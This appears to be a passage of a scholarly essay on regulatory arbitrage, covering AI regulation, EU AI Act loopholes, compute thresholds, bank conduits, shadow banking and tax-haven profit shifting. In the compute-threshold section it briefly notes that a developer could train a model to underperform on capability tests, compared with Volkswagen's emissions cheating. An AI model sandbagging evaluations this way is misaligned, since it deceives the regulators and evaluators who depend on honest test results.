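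The shortcut works because the enforcer needs to learn only the actor's type. With a second enforcer, that is no longer true. Suppose a firm has a laboratory in country A and needs somewhere to manufacture. Country A charges 4 for a license that covers only the laboratory and 9 for a full license that also covers manufacturing. Country B sets its own fee for a manufacturing license. Before fees, the firm earns 20 with its laboratory in A and its factory in B, 17 with both in A, and 8 with the laboratory alone.

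If the firm manufactures in B, it keeps 16 minus B's fee. If it buys A's full license, it keeps 8. So B can charge up to 8 before it loses the factory, and at any lower fee nobody buys A's full license. If A stopped offering that license, the firm's next best choice would be the laboratory alone, which leaves it with 4, and B could charge up to 12. A's full license therefore lowers B's maximum fee by a third, even when nobody buys it.

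If A replaces its two licenses with a question about the firm's type, all firms give the same answer and receive the laboratory license, because the firms in the example are alike. With the full license gone, B can raise its fee. A needed to learn B's fee, which the firm knows. The rival's offer has become part of the actor's private information, and a question about the firm's own costs does not reveal it.

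Rule-maker A could also ask the firm about B's offer. But B may be asking the firm about A's offer and adjusting its own terms to the answer. To describe B's mechanism fully, the firm would have to report how B responds to reports about A, which may depend on how A responds to reports about B, and so on without end. Epstein and Peters, in *A Revelation Principle for Competing Mechanisms* (1999), proved that there is a language rich enough to express this whole regress. The revelation principle therefore still holds, but in a form that is hard to use for designing an actual rule.

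Martimort and Stole offered a more practical answer in *The Revelation and Delegation Principles in Common Agency Games* (2002). When several enforcers deal with a single actor, studying menus is enough. Each enforcer lists options and lets the actor pick. The actor's choice from one enforcer's menu can then depend on what another enforcer is offering, without anyone having to describe that other offer.

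Menus are not enough in general when there are many actors. Yamashita's *Mechanism Games with Multiple Principals and Three or More Agents* (2010) considers enforcers who ask all the actors what to do and follow the majority. One liar cannot change the result, so the actors can reliably report that a rival has changed its terms, and the enforcers can punish the rival. This can sustain almost any outcome that gives each enforcer more than a certain minimum, including strict rules everywhere and lax rules everywhere. *Keeping the Agents in the Dark* (Attar, Campioni, Mariotti and Pavan, 2021) shows that an enforcer can protect itself against such punishments by privately telling different actors different things about how its own mechanism works, and develops a new version of the revelation principle that allows for this.

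These results make it hard to predict or rule out a race to the bottom from theory alone. Their practical importance depends on how much rule-makers hide. Country A can read country B's statutes, but it can't see the private tax rulings B grants or how often B's inspectors ignore violations, while the firm that benefits is likely to know both.

### A game of AI regulation

*AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, applies this kind of reasoning to AI in a game without equations. A government first decides whether to regulate conduct on its own territory. If it does, companies comply, leave the market, or move the regulated activity abroad while still serving customers in the country. The paper calls this last choice evasion, although it is often legal. The government then either accepts the situation or extends its law to conduct abroad.

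The game can end with no regulation, with compliance, with a mixture of compliance and evasion, or with companies withdrawing. If companies expect the government to extend its law, moving is a wasted expense and they may comply from the start. Lancieri and colleagues give this as one reason why evasion is fairly rare even among digital firms. Moving worked for Google Books. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defense, and showed snippets to readers in Europe without incurring European copyright liability for the scanning. In another case, the American government extended its law. After a court held that Microsoft did not have to hand over emails stored in Europe, Congress passed the CLOUD Act of 2018, which required American companies to produce data wherever they keep it.

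In the international version of the game, a company can share its gains with its host country, as Ireland's technology firms did through well-paid jobs and exports. This gives the host a reason to keep its rules light and other countries a reason to match them. But many overlapping foreign laws make companies build a different product for each market, which is costly where scale matters. The result may be separate national rules that coexist peacefully, a negotiated common standard, a strict standard that companies adopt worldwide because one large market requires it, or markets that split apart.

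Lancieri and colleagues expect AI regulation to be mostly fragmented, with some cooperation among allies, because governments treat AI as a matter of national security and will not accept another country's rules. In a shorter article for ProMarket, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold write that the American executive order of January 2025, which withdrew several AI safety measures, may encourage companies to move to the United States. The game has no payoffs, so it can be used to sort possible outcomes but not to estimate how likely each one is. The forecast of fragmentation also relies partly on a judgment that limited access to data would hold back AI developers more than limited access to chips.

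Extending a law abroad would do little about an AI agent that sold nothing and kept nothing in the country that passed it. Even a company with European customers may keep part of its activity beyond the reach of EU law. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, wherever they are based. But copyright is territorial, and Lancieri and colleagues consider it an open question whether EU copyright law covers training done elsewhere. Until a court settles this, a company has a reason to train its models outside the EU and sell them inside it.

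## Legal analysis: rules tied to legal form and officials who look through it

A court deciding whether EU copyright law covers AI training abroad must choose between a narrow reading of the law's words and a broad reading of its purpose. Judges have faced similar choices for centuries in cases about loans, taxes and jobs. Their decisions matter for regulatory arbitrage because an actor gains nothing from a new legal form if officials disregard it.

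### Why categories invite redesign

Legislators write rules for categories such as bank, employee, debt and provider because they cannot judge every arrangement individually. People can then work out their duties in advance, and inspectors can apply the rules without reconstructing the economics of each deal. But every category has a boundary, and Nabilou (2017), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and Hedge Fund Regulation*, cites the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that effective regulation puts firms inside the boundary at a disadvantage to those just outside, so business moves outside it. Nabilou traces the pattern back to ancient Greece, where physicians got around the Hippocratic code's restrictions on abortion by leaving the work to midwives.

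In Fleischer's account, arbitrage becomes possible when two sets of rules classify the same transaction differently, when one set treats two transactions with the same cash flows differently, or when the treatment of a transaction changes over time. For example, a company might close a deal the week before a new tax begins. Cauble (2017), in *Exploiting Regulatory Inconsistencies*, gives an example of the first kind, a security that counts as debt for tax purposes and as equity under the capital rules for financial firms. Cauble does not think such a clash is necessarily a problem. A tax office and a bank supervisor classify the security for different purposes, and they may both be right. Arbitrage of any kind is worthwhile only if the savings exceed the extra cost of the new structure.

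### A loan built from other contracts

Options are the clearest example of two transactions with the same cash flows. A put option gives its holder the right to sell a share at a fixed price, and a call option gives its holder the right to buy one. Suppose a share costs $100 and the interest rate is 5 percent. An investor buys the share, buys a put at $105 and sells a call at $105, both exercisable in exactly one year. If the share ends the year below $105, the investor uses the put to sell it for $105. If it ends above $105, the owner of the call buys it from the investor for $105.

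| Share price after a year | Gain on the put | Loss on the call | Investor's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | $25 | 0 | $105 |
| $105 | 0 | 0 | $105 |
| $130 | 0 | $25 | $105 |

Knoll (2008), in *The Ancient Roots of Modern Financial Innovation*, writes this relationship, known as put-call parity, as

PV(E) = S + P − C.

S is the price of the share, P and C are the prices of the put and the call, and PV(E) is today's value of a guaranteed payment of E dollars on the exercise date. Here E is $105, so PV(E) is $105/1.05, or $100. Since the share also costs $100, the two options must cost the same, and the money from selling the call pays for the put. The investor pays $100 now and is sure to receive $105 a year later, which is a loan at 5 percent, though no document mentions a lender, a borrower or interest.

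Competition among traders keeps the equation true. If the bundle cost only $99, a trader could borrow $100, buy the bundle, keep the spare dollar and later repay the debt with the bundle's $105 payoff. The equation assumes that the share pays no dividend and that everyone keeps their promises.

A lender can use the bundle to escape a usury law, which caps the interest on loans. Knoll repeats a textbook story about Russell Sage, a nineteenth-century American financier who bought shares from a customer at the market price and traded the two options with that customer at made-up prices. In the example, if the customer paid $6.25 more for the call than Sage paid for the put, Sage would pay out $93.75, receive $105 and earn 12 percent. According to the story, bank examiners let the deal stand because they could not tell that it was a loan. Knoll had argued earlier, in *Put-Call Parity and the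 Law* (2002), that parity undermines tax law's distinction between owners and others with a financial interest in an asset, and intensifies competition between regulators.

### What holds arbitrage back

Fleischer names five constraints that limit how far large companies can use techniques like this to avoid costly rules, and Pollman summarizes and extends them. Legal constraints are provisions written against avoidance, such as catch-all clauses. Since 1993, American tax law has had a provision aimed at deals like the investor's, which can treat the $5 as ordinary income even if the paperwork shows a capital gain.

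An artificial structure usually adds to transaction costs, which are the expense of finding partners, bargaining with them and checking that they perform. It can also make the product worse. After lawsuits brought down the music-sharing service Napster, the designers of Gnutella built a network that nobody owned or controlled, which left copyright holders with almost no one to sue. The network was unstable and performed poorly, and Kazaa, from the next generation of file-sharing software, brought back some hierarchy.

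Professional constraints come from a lawyer's need to protect their reputation, and ethical constraints come from their conscience. Fleischer thinks both may be almost trivial in practice. Political constraints affect companies that expect to need a favor from government later, such as approval of a merger.

Pollman adds social license, the public's acceptance of a business. Uber used a tool called Greyball to show a fake version of its app to officials investigating the company. In 2017 London's transport authority cited the tool when it refused to renew Uber's license. Uber won a shorter license on appeal in 2018, after agreeing to new reporting duties and an independent board to oversee its British operations. That same year, New York City capped the number of ride-hailing vehicles and set a minimum wage that raised drivers' pay by about 23 percent, which reduced what Uber gained by not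 employing them.

Social license depends on customers who watch a firm's conduct and care about it. Nabilou explains why hedge funds, private investment funds for wealthy and professional investors, face little of this pressure. Their investors are sophisticated, and the funds disclose little, can move easily, and in many cases close within a few years. An AI agent that could shed a bad record would face even less pressure.

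A company that moves to escape one law must also accept the new location's other laws, workers and investors, which discourages moving a whole company more than moving a single activity. Amazon moved drone research to Canada and Britain when American aviation rules were restrictive. But when it chose sites for a second headquarters, it picked the Washington and New York areas, two of the most expensive in the country, for their workers and political connections. It later dropped New York after local opposition. A company may also prefer to change the law. Uber could argue that its drivers fitted an existing category of contractor, but taxi rules in most cities left no room for its business, so it campaigned for new ones.

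### Officials who look through the form

Recharacterization is an official decision to treat an arrangement according to its substance rather than its legal label. Knoll describes an early example. The medieval Church banned interest, so an English landholder who needed money would transfer land to a financier and keep the right to buy it back on an agreed date. The financier collected the rents in the meantime, and kept the land if the landholder paid even slightly late. By the seventeenth century, the Court of Chancery routinely let landholders reclaim their land after the date by paying principal and interest, much as if the sale had been a loan. Financiers could then never be sure they owned the land, so the court created foreclosure, a procedure that ends the landholder's right to reclaim it, and the modern mortgage developed from this.

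The leading American tax case is *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held valuable shares in another firm, and paying those shares out to her directly would have been a taxable dividend. In September 1928 she set up a new company, had the old one transfer the shares to it, then dissolved it within days and took the shares herself. She sold them and claimed that she owed only the lower tax on capital gains, because the law exempted transfers made in a corporate reorganization. Her steps followed the statute's wording, and the Supreme Court agreed that taxpayers may arrange their affairs to pay less tax. But it held that this was not the kind of reorganization Congress meant, because the new company did no business and existed only to pass the shares to her.

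American courts developed the economic substance doctrine from such cases, and Congress wrote it into the tax code in 2010. When the doctrine is relevant, a transaction counts only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position, apart from its effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose other than saving that tax. The penalty for failing this test is 20 percent of the unpaid tax, or 40 percent if the taxpayer did not disclose the relevant facts.

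Courts make similar judgments about employment status. Uber's British contracts described drivers as independent businesses and Uber as their booking agent. In *Uber v Aslam* (2021), the UK Supreme Court gave more weight to how the drivers worked in practice. Uber set the fares and penalized drivers who turned down too many trips. The court held that the drivers were "workers", a British category with a right to the minimum wage and paid leave. California's highest court adopted a test in 2018 that presumed such drivers to be employees, and the legislature wrote it into law in 2019. Uber and other companies responded by spending about $200 million on a ballot measure to exempt the drivers from it, and voters passed the measure in 2020.

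Companies sometimes benefit when officials look at substance over form. American banks generally may not own real estate other than their own premises, but some Islamic home loans avoid interest by having the bank buy the house and resell it to the client at a higher price, paid in installments. The federal bank regulator approved these deals in 1999, two years after it approved a version based on leasing, because it considered them functionally equivalent to ordinary lending. The product also needs approval from religious scholars, who gave it based on the form of the contracts, which contained no interest.

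### The price of looking through

Recharacterization is slow. Gregory waited more than six years for a final answer, and Uber's drivers waited more than four after their first win in an employment tribunal. Recharacterization also leaves honest parties unsure of their legal position. In *Adar Bays, LLC v. GeneSYS ID, Inc.*, a lender could convert debt into the borrower's shares at a 35 percent discount, so that $65 of debt bought $100 of stock. The courts had to decide whether to count the value of that option as interest under New York's 25 percent cap. New York's highest court held in 2021 that it counts, and that a loan above the cap is void from the start, so a lender who misjudges the question can lose the principal as well as the interest.

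The approach also needs officials who understand what they are reviewing, and Sage's examiners did not. Advance rulings, like those on Islamic home loans, reduce the uncertainty but require even more expertise. Partnoy's proposal to ask whether the parties reasonably believed they deserved favorable treatment would add a dispute about what the parties were thinking.

None of this makes rules pointless. Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, complains that writers who call every kind of legal avoidance "regulatory arbitrage" encourage the view that all regulation is futile. The English mortgage is a counterexample to that view, because judges and financiers adapted to each other and borrowers ended up better protected.

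But an actor can escape a new legal classification by leaving the jurisdiction or treaty that imposes it. After litigation in the Netherlands, Kazaa's founders sold the software to a company incorporated in Vanuatu, which had no copyright law. Japan long used a scientific exemption in the international whaling rules to kill hundreds of whales a year. In 2014, the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic program was not for purposes of scientific research. In 2019, Japan left the treaty and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

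### Redesigning around the EU AI Act

Yew and colleagues sort possible maneuvers under the AI Act by how much of the law each avoids. A company may try to put its system outside the Act, fit it into an exemption, or move it into a category with lighter duties. They cite estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17 percent to development costs. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide revenue for practices the Act bans, and €15 million or 3 percent for most other breaches. A company therefore has good reason to look for ways to avoid the Act's duties without violating its wording.

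A firm cannot escape the Act just by moving abroad. The Act covers anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also covers foreign providers and deployers (the organizations that use a system) when people use the system's output in the Union. The preamble lists preventing circumvention as a reason for this second rule, but it refers to output "intended" for use in the Union, which is narrower.

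A company might respond by putting a person between the AI system and Europe. Suppose a European lender sends loan applications to a contractor outside the European Union. An AI system there scores them, and a clerk reads the scores and sends back a decision. The contractor can argue that only the clerk's decision entered the Union. Yew and colleagues describe a version that uses ordinary software instead of a clerk. AI models abroad label the speech and images in a video, and a simple rule-based program merges the labels into one tag for European users to search.

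Google once argued that an Illinois law on biometric data did not apply to it because the processing took place on remote servers. The judge refused to dismiss the case, pointing out that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from Illinois. A European court could similarly rely on where the loan applicants live. It could also apply a general principle of EU law against abuse. In a 2000 case about export subsidies for potato products that went to Switzerland and came straight back, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company loses an advantage if it met the formal conditions artificially to gain it and defeated the purpose of the rules. Using a clerk who approves every score in seconds looks open to challenge under that test, unlike using one who often disagrees with the system. In either case, the contractor would argue that a fine of up to 3 percent of revenue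 requires a clearer warning.

Companies could also exploit the exemptions. The exemption for scientific research does not clearly exclude commercial laboratories, so a company could develop a product as research and then use the results in its business. Open-source releases also get lighter treatment, which a company might obtain by publishing a model that hardly anyone else can afford to run.

Other maneuvers concern the company's role under the Act. Providers have the heaviest duties, and a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes a provider. To avoid this, a deployer could steer the system with written instructions instead of retraining it, even if the effect is the same. Yew and colleagues recommend clearer definitions, technical standards and independent risk assessments. The maneuvers they describe are hypotheses backed mainly by analogies from other fields, so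 they are better evidence of weaknesses in the Act than of what companies do.

### What the thresholds count

Officials can avoid much of this argument about substance by using numerical thresholds, but then a company can see exactly how far it has to shrink to escape a rule. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank that wants many financial thresholds repealed or reformed, reports that a $10 billion asset limit in American rules on debit card fees encouraged banks and technology firms to form partnerships designed largely to stay under it.

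AI laws mostly set thresholds for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also take company size into account.

| Law | What it counts | Wording that limits restructuring |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models with "systemic risk") | More than 10²⁵ operations in training | The European Commission can designate models below the line |
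| SB 53 (large developers) | More than 10²⁶ operations, and over $500 million in revenue the previous year | Counts the developer's later fine-tuning, and the revenue of affiliates |
| RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | More than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in compute costs | Also covers models distilled from a frontier model for more than $5 million |

Amendments later brought the RAISE Act closer to SB 53, with the same $500 million revenue line.

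A company planning a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations could cut it to 0.9 × 10²⁵ and recover the lost performance by letting the model reason for longer when people use it, since that compute does not count. It could also use distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a large one. Yew and colleagues add that spreading training over many devices can make the total hard to measure, which gives the developer an excuse for not knowing it. The EU Act's preamble partly addresses distillation by counting compute spent on generating synthetic training data. The Commission can address more of these cases by designating a model for its capabilities or market reach, provided it knows what the model can do. A developer can hide those capabilities by choosing tests that understate them or training the model to underperform on tests, much as Volkswagen fitted cars with devices that cut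 emissions during inspections.

Revenue is harder to disguise, but a revenue threshold can miss companies that spend heavily on training. SB 53 would not count a new laboratory as a large developer if it spent $2 billion of its investors' money on training and earned almost nothing. Splitting a company into subsidiaries would not avoid the threshold, because the law adds up the revenue of all companies under common control. But an independently owned laboratory with one very large customer would count only its own revenue. California's vetoed SB 1047 went further and would have required courts to disregard corporate formalities when affiliated companies had arranged their structure to avoid liability and that structure would frustrate recovery. SB 53 has no such clause, though it requires a state agency to review its definitions every year.

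How a law combines its tests matters as much as where it sets the thresholds. SB 53 requires both a large model and a large company, so a developer can escape the heavier duties by staying under either threshold. Under the EU Act, either a model's compute or a Commission decision can trigger the heavier duties, so a developer has to avoid both.

### Regulating the company or the model

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment that rules for the most advanced AI should apply to companies, identified for example by their spending on AI research and development, rather than to models above a compute threshold. A compute threshold goes out of date as training methods improve. Many of the risks also arise from what a company does across all its models, such as how well it protects its secrets or how it uses unreleased systems internally. A company can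 also redesign its next model in months, but it would find it much harder to hide a billion-dollar research budget from its auditors and investors.

The obvious objection is that a small company may build something dangerous at low cost, especially by adapting an open-weight model, while a large one may spend heavily on harmless products. Corporate boundaries can also shift. *Regulatory Arbitrage Within the Firm*, a study of American banking groups, found that after stricter capital rules took effect in 2015, holding companies took equity out of their lightly regulated subsidiaries to strengthen their banks. The banks then had 5 to 8 percentage points more spare capital than comparable standalone banks, but the groups as a whole had no more equity than before. An AI group could likewise concentrate its safety staff in the one subsidiary that inspectors visit, so a rule for companies has to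 cover the whole group.

Applying the AI Act to an agent also requires finding a provider, which the Act defines as a person, company, public authority or other body. An untethered agent has no such person or body behind it that anyone can find. Legislators would have to either create a company form for agents or place the duties on whoever supplies the agents.

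## Statistical studies of banks and the firms that replace them

Banks report their finances every quarter, and many of the rules they face are numerical. Researchers can therefore work out what a rule cost each bank and check whether the banks that escaped it were the ones with the most to gain.

These studies most often examine the rule that sets a bank's minimum capital, meaning its shareholders' money. A bank that makes $100 of loans with $8 of capital can lose $8 before its depositors and other lenders lose anything. Bank owners tend to prefer less capital than is good for everyone else, since they don't bear the full cost of a banking crisis. The international rules known as Basel I required capital worth 8 percent of a bank's assets, with each asset weighted by its supposed risk. They counted an ordinary business loan at its full value and some government bonds at zero.

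### The conduit

Before 2008, many large banks moved loans and securities off their books into separate companies called conduits. A conduit typically bought assets that would be repaid over three to five years and paid for them by selling short-term debt called commercial paper. This paper usually fell due within 30 days, so the conduit had to keep selling new paper to repay the old. Cautious investors such as money market funds bought the paper because the bank behind the conduit promised to repay them if the conduit could not.

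The capital a bank needed depended on the type of guarantee it gave. Under a credit guarantee, the bank had to pay even if the conduit's assets defaulted, and regulators required as much capital as if the assets were on its own books. Under a liquidity guarantee, the bank paid only if the assets were not in default. American regulators treated this as protection against a temporary shortage of cash and at first required no capital, then a tenth of the amount for a credit guarantee under a 2004 rule.

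Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, explain how banks made the second promise nearly as strong as the first. The contracts defined default by a slow-moving measure, such as the share of borrowers behind on their payments. Since the commercial paper fell due within weeks, investors could almost always collect their money before the assets officially defaulted.

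The table shows the calculation for $1 billion of ordinary loans. It uses Acharya and colleagues' assumption that capital costs a bank 5 percentage points a year more than short-term debt. The assumed earnings of a conduit, about $1 million a year per billion dollars, are based on the few banks that published such figures.

| Arrangement | Capital required | Extra yearly cost of capital | Yearly profit or loss |
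|---|---|---|---|
| Conduit with a credit guarantee | $80 million | $4 million | −$3 million |
| Conduit with a liquidity guarantee, before the 2004 rule | 0 | 0 | $1 million |
| Conduit with a liquidity guarantee, under the 2004 rule | $8 million | $0.4 million | $0.6 million |

On these numbers, a conduit made money only because of its regulatory treatment.

American banks also had to hold capital against their total assets, however risky those assets were, so they needed to keep conduits off their balance sheets. In 2001 the energy company Enron went bankrupt after hiding debts in similar vehicles. Accounting rule-makers then told banks to put conduits back on their balance sheets unless an outsider took on the conduit's expected loss. Defaults had been so rare that this expected loss was only about 0.1 percent of a conduit's assets. A bank could therefore remove $1 billion from its balance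 sheet by selling about $1 million of notes that carried the expected loss, while keeping almost all the risk of a severe downturn. Citibank restructured two conduits worth $93 billion and kept less than $1 billion of their assets on its balance sheet.

Regulators could have stopped this, since they had authority over the banks and the accounting rules had given them a reason to demand full capital. Instead, they made the exclusion of conduits from the risk-weighted capital calculation permanent. Spain and Portugal required the same capital for assets in a conduit as for assets on a bank's books, and their banks sponsored no conduits.

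### Who bore the losses

By July 2007, conduits had about $1.3 trillion of paper outstanding. On August 9, the French bank BNP Paribas suspended withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities, and many investors stopped buying conduits' new paper. The amount outstanding fell to $833 billion by December, and the banks had to honor their guarantees.

Acharya and colleagues tracked whether investors were repaid through the end of 2008. Conduits representing only 2.5 percent of the paper defaulted, and none of those had a credit or liquidity guarantee. The default rate was 7.4 percent where the conduit could delay repayment, and 16.6 percent for structured investment vehicles, which also issued debt that no bank had guaranteed. Acharya and colleagues estimate that the sponsors, mostly banks, lost between $68 billion and $204 billion, and outside investors between $2 billion and $5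 billion. They assumed losses of 5 to 15 percent of the assets because the actual losses were not public. The repayment record is firmer evidence than these estimates that the risk had stayed with the banks.

The losses were especially dangerous for banks with large conduits and little capital. The German bank Sachsen Landesbank would have needed about 80 percent more capital if its conduits had been on its books. It was the first bank to need a bailout, eight days after the run began.

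Acharya and colleagues also tested whether capital rules were the motive, using 126 large American and European banks between 2000 and 2006. Conduit paper with liquidity guarantees averaged 25 percent of a bank's equity. When a bank's ratio of equity to assets rose by 2.6 percentage points, this figure fell by about 10 points. Credit guarantees protected investors nearly as well but did not save the bank capital, and their use had no clear relationship to a bank's equity. This makes it unlikely that banks short of equity used conduits for reasons unrelated to capital rules.

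The official capital ratio, by contrast, had no statistically significant relationship with the use of conduits, probably because banks were using conduits to keep that ratio up. A supervisor who watched only the official ratio could therefore have missed the arbitrage.

### Corporate loans that left the banks

A bank that sells a loan outright gives up the risk. *The Rise of Shadow Banking* (Irani, Iyer and colleagues, 2021) studied such sales in the American market for syndicated loans, which are large corporate loans that several lenders share. It used a confidential government register that lists every lender's share each year. Shadow banks' share of term loans, which a company borrows in full and repays by a set date, rose from about 20 percent in 1993 to 70 percent in 2014.

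The researchers compared banks that held shares of the same loan in the same year, so the borrower's problems cannot explain why one bank sold its share and another didn't. Banks whose capital had weakened were more likely to sell. The effect was stronger when capital was scarce throughout the market, and for troubled loans, which banks must hold more capital against.

A bank's capital may also fall for reasons that affect its lending, such as bad management. Irani and colleagues therefore studied banks that became short of capital because the United States carried out the Basel III reforms in unexpected ways, which were unrelated to the banks' corporate lending. These banks also sold more of their loans, and shadow banks took over the funding.

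The effect was moderate. When the average capital of the banks in a loan was one standard deviation lower (a typical gap between banks), the shadow banks' share was 3.25 percentage points higher, compared with an average of about 23 percent. Differences in capital between banks would therefore account for only a small part of the rise since 1993. Capital rules may have had a larger effect by making lending more expensive for every bank, but comparing banks that hold the same loan cannot show a cost they all share.

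Irani and colleagues found that the new lenders were less reliable in a crisis. Shadow banks have no insured deposits and may have little access to emergency loans from the central bank. In 2008, companies had more trouble renewing loans that shadow banks had funded, particularly when the lenders were hedge funds or securities dealers, whose funding could disappear quickly. The prices of loans with more shadow-bank funding also fell further.

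Some lending stayed with banks. When a bank sold its share of a credit line, which lets a company borrow whenever it needs to, another bank bought it about 92 percent of the time. For term loans, a shadow bank bought the share about 70 percent of the time. A lender that provides a credit line must be able to find cash at short notice, which is easier for a bank with deposits.

### Regulation and technology in the mortgage market

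Shadow banks' share of new American home loans roughly doubled between 2007 and 2015. Banks faced heavier regulation after the financial crisis, and new lenders had made it possible to apply for a mortgage online. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2017), in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, tried to separate the effects of these two changes.

"Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks" measures the effect of regulation by comparing places where banks had come under more regulatory pressure, for example from capital requirements, with places where they had come under less. Banks lost more business where the pressure was greater, and shadow banks took over part of what they lost. The paper measures the effect of technology by comparing online lenders with other shadow banks, which operate under similarly light rules. Online lenders charged higher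 interest to the borrowers most likely to value convenience, which suggests that these borrowers were paying for a better service.

They then used a model of the mortgage market to estimate how much of the growth came from each cause. The 2017 draft attributed about 55 percent to regulation and 35 percent to technology. The version published in 2018 put the figures at about 60 and 30 percent. The small change is reassuring, but both versions depend on the same kind of model, which could attribute a bank's retreat to regulation when it had some other cause.

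Even if the 60 percent is right, not all of it is arbitrage in the sense of a firm restructuring its own business. When a bank turns down a borrower who then goes to a mortgage company, neither the borrower nor the mortgage company has evaded a rule. But the effect on the enforcer is similar, because more of the lending now takes place outside the rules for banks, even if no bank has restructured to escape them.

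*Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2022), a later study of the $10 trillion mortgage market, found that shadow banks replace banks mainly in loans that are easy to sell. They struggle to compete when the lender must keep the loan. Many American mortgages are easy to sell because the government-backed companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy them. A mortgage company that relies on these buyers must meet their standards, so it still faces some outside control even though bank capital rules do not apply to it.

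### The same bank under two examiners

How strict a rule is also depends on who enforces it. American banks can choose a national or state charter, which determines their supervisor. A simple comparison of banks under strict and lenient supervisors would be misleading, because risky banks may seek out lenient supervisors.

Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) avoided this problem in *Inconsistent Regulators* by using a 1994 law that led federal and state examiners to take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks. Each turn lasted 12 or 18 months, depending mainly on the bank's size, so a bank could not choose its examiner and an examiner could not wait for a bank to get into trouble before inspecting it. Both graded banks from 1 (best) to 5 under the same rules. Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, while state examiners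 more often raised the grade again. The gap was widest in the management grade, which leaves the most room for judgment.

Banks also changed their conduct under federal examiners, reporting more bad loans, higher capital ratios and lower profits. Some of these changes began shortly before the federal examiners arrived, which suggests that banks were preparing for them. This preparation would have made the two sets of grades more alike, so the true difference in strictness may be larger than the measured one. The rotation covered only banks that had scored 1 or 2 at their last examination, so the results are weaker evidence of how examiners treat banks already in serious trouble.

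States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures. This link is weaker evidence than the grades, because states were not randomly assigned lenient or strict examiners. A weak local economy could produce both leniency and failures, and Agarwal and colleagues found that state examiners were more lenient where unemployment was high. They also found that understaffed state agencies were more lenient, but saw no sign that examiners were lenient in order to get jobs at the banks. In the 2013 draft, they stated that inconsistency makes regulation less effective, but in the journal version (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) they wrote only that it "may" do so.

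Evidence on banks that switch supervisors is harder to interpret, since switching is a choice. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier work by Richard Rosen and Marcelo Rezende that suggests banks look for more lenient supervisors. In their own data, whether a bank entered or relocated to a state was related to how lenient that state's examiners were compared with federal ones. But few banks in the rotation changed charters or moved, and they were no more likely to do so under a federal examiner than under a state one. A year or so with a stricter examiner was apparently not enough to make them leave. JPMorgan Chase, which was too large for the rotation, moved its main bank from a national charter to a state one and later back again.

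### How much of the growth is arbitrage

No single percentage covers all finance outside banks. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, defines shadow banking broadly enough to cover nonbank lending in general. Totals based on this definition measure the sector's size but can't explain its growth, because they combine loans that banks gave up because of capital rules with loans that banks would never have made.

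For conduits, arbitrage appears to have been a main motive, since the banks kept the risk and would have lost money if they had had to hold full capital against it. For mortgages, the best estimate is that regulation explains somewhat more than half of the growth. For corporate loans, capital shortages at particular banks explain a smaller part. Investors' demand for loans and better ways of assessing borrowers may explain much of the rest. Irani and colleagues also cite research that attributes some of the growth to deregulation, which let banks combine more kinds of business.

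Private credit, which usually means loans that investment funds make directly to companies and keep, is harder to study in this way. The register that Irani and colleagues used includes only loans above $20 million that at least three supervised institutions share, or that a lender has partly sold to at least two. It omits loans that a fund makes by itself and loans that a bank decided not to make. Researchers can see when a bank sells its share of an existing loan to a fund, but not when a company goes straight to the fund because it expects the bank to refuse.

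These designs measure responses to a particular rule well, because they compare similar banks, loans or examinations. They do not show whether the responses did harm overall. Irani and colleagues draw no conclusion about welfare, since shadow banks may make credit cheaper in normal years even if they withdraw it in a crisis. The risk may also return to the banks through loans to shadow banks. Irani and colleagues cite a study by Kim, Plosser and Santos, which examined American guidance that banks should lend more cautiously to heavily indebted companies. Shadow banks took over some of that lending, possibly with money borrowed from banks.

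## Statistical studies of profits and wealth moved to tax havens

Evidence of the profits and savings in tax havens is scattered across many countries' records, so economists have had to infer both amounts from statistics that governments and banks collect for other purposes.

### How one invoice moves a profit

Suppose a coffee chain has a French subsidiary with sales of €100 million and costs of €80 million. The group transfers its trademark to an affiliate in a tax haven, which then charges the French subsidiary 15 percent of its sales to use the name.

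| | Before the invoice | After the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Profit in France | €20 million | €5 million |
| French tax at 25% | €5 million | €1.25 million |
| Profit in the haven | 0 | €15 million |
| Haven tax at 5% | 0 | €0.75 million |
| Total tax | €5 million | €2 million |

The group saves €3 million a year, although its staff, coffee and shops stay the same. Economists call this profit shifting. Groups can also shift profits by mispricing the goods their subsidiaries sell to each other, or through internal loans like those in Hong and Smart's model.

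The main legal safeguard is the arm's-length principle, which requires a corporate group to charge its own subsidiaries what it would charge an unrelated company. Officials can check the price of coffee beans against the market, but they have little to compare a trademark fee with if no outsider has ever licensed that trademark.

A company can move a trademark abroad by signing a contract, without moving the machines, workers and suppliers a factory needs. In 2016 Google's parent company, Alphabet, booked $19.2 billion of revenue in Bermuda, where it had hardly any employees. Comparing profits with wages helps researchers tell the two kinds of move apart, because a factory brings both to its new country and a trademark brings only profits.

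### Comparing profits with wages

Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman (2022), in *The Missing Profits of Nations*, used statistics on the wages and profits of foreign-controlled firms in each country. In high-tax countries, local firms typically earn 30 to 40 cents of profit for each dollar they pay in wages, and foreign firms earn slightly less. In Ireland, foreign firms earned about $8 for each dollar of wages, and local firms about 50 cents. The method treats the whole gap as shifted profit:

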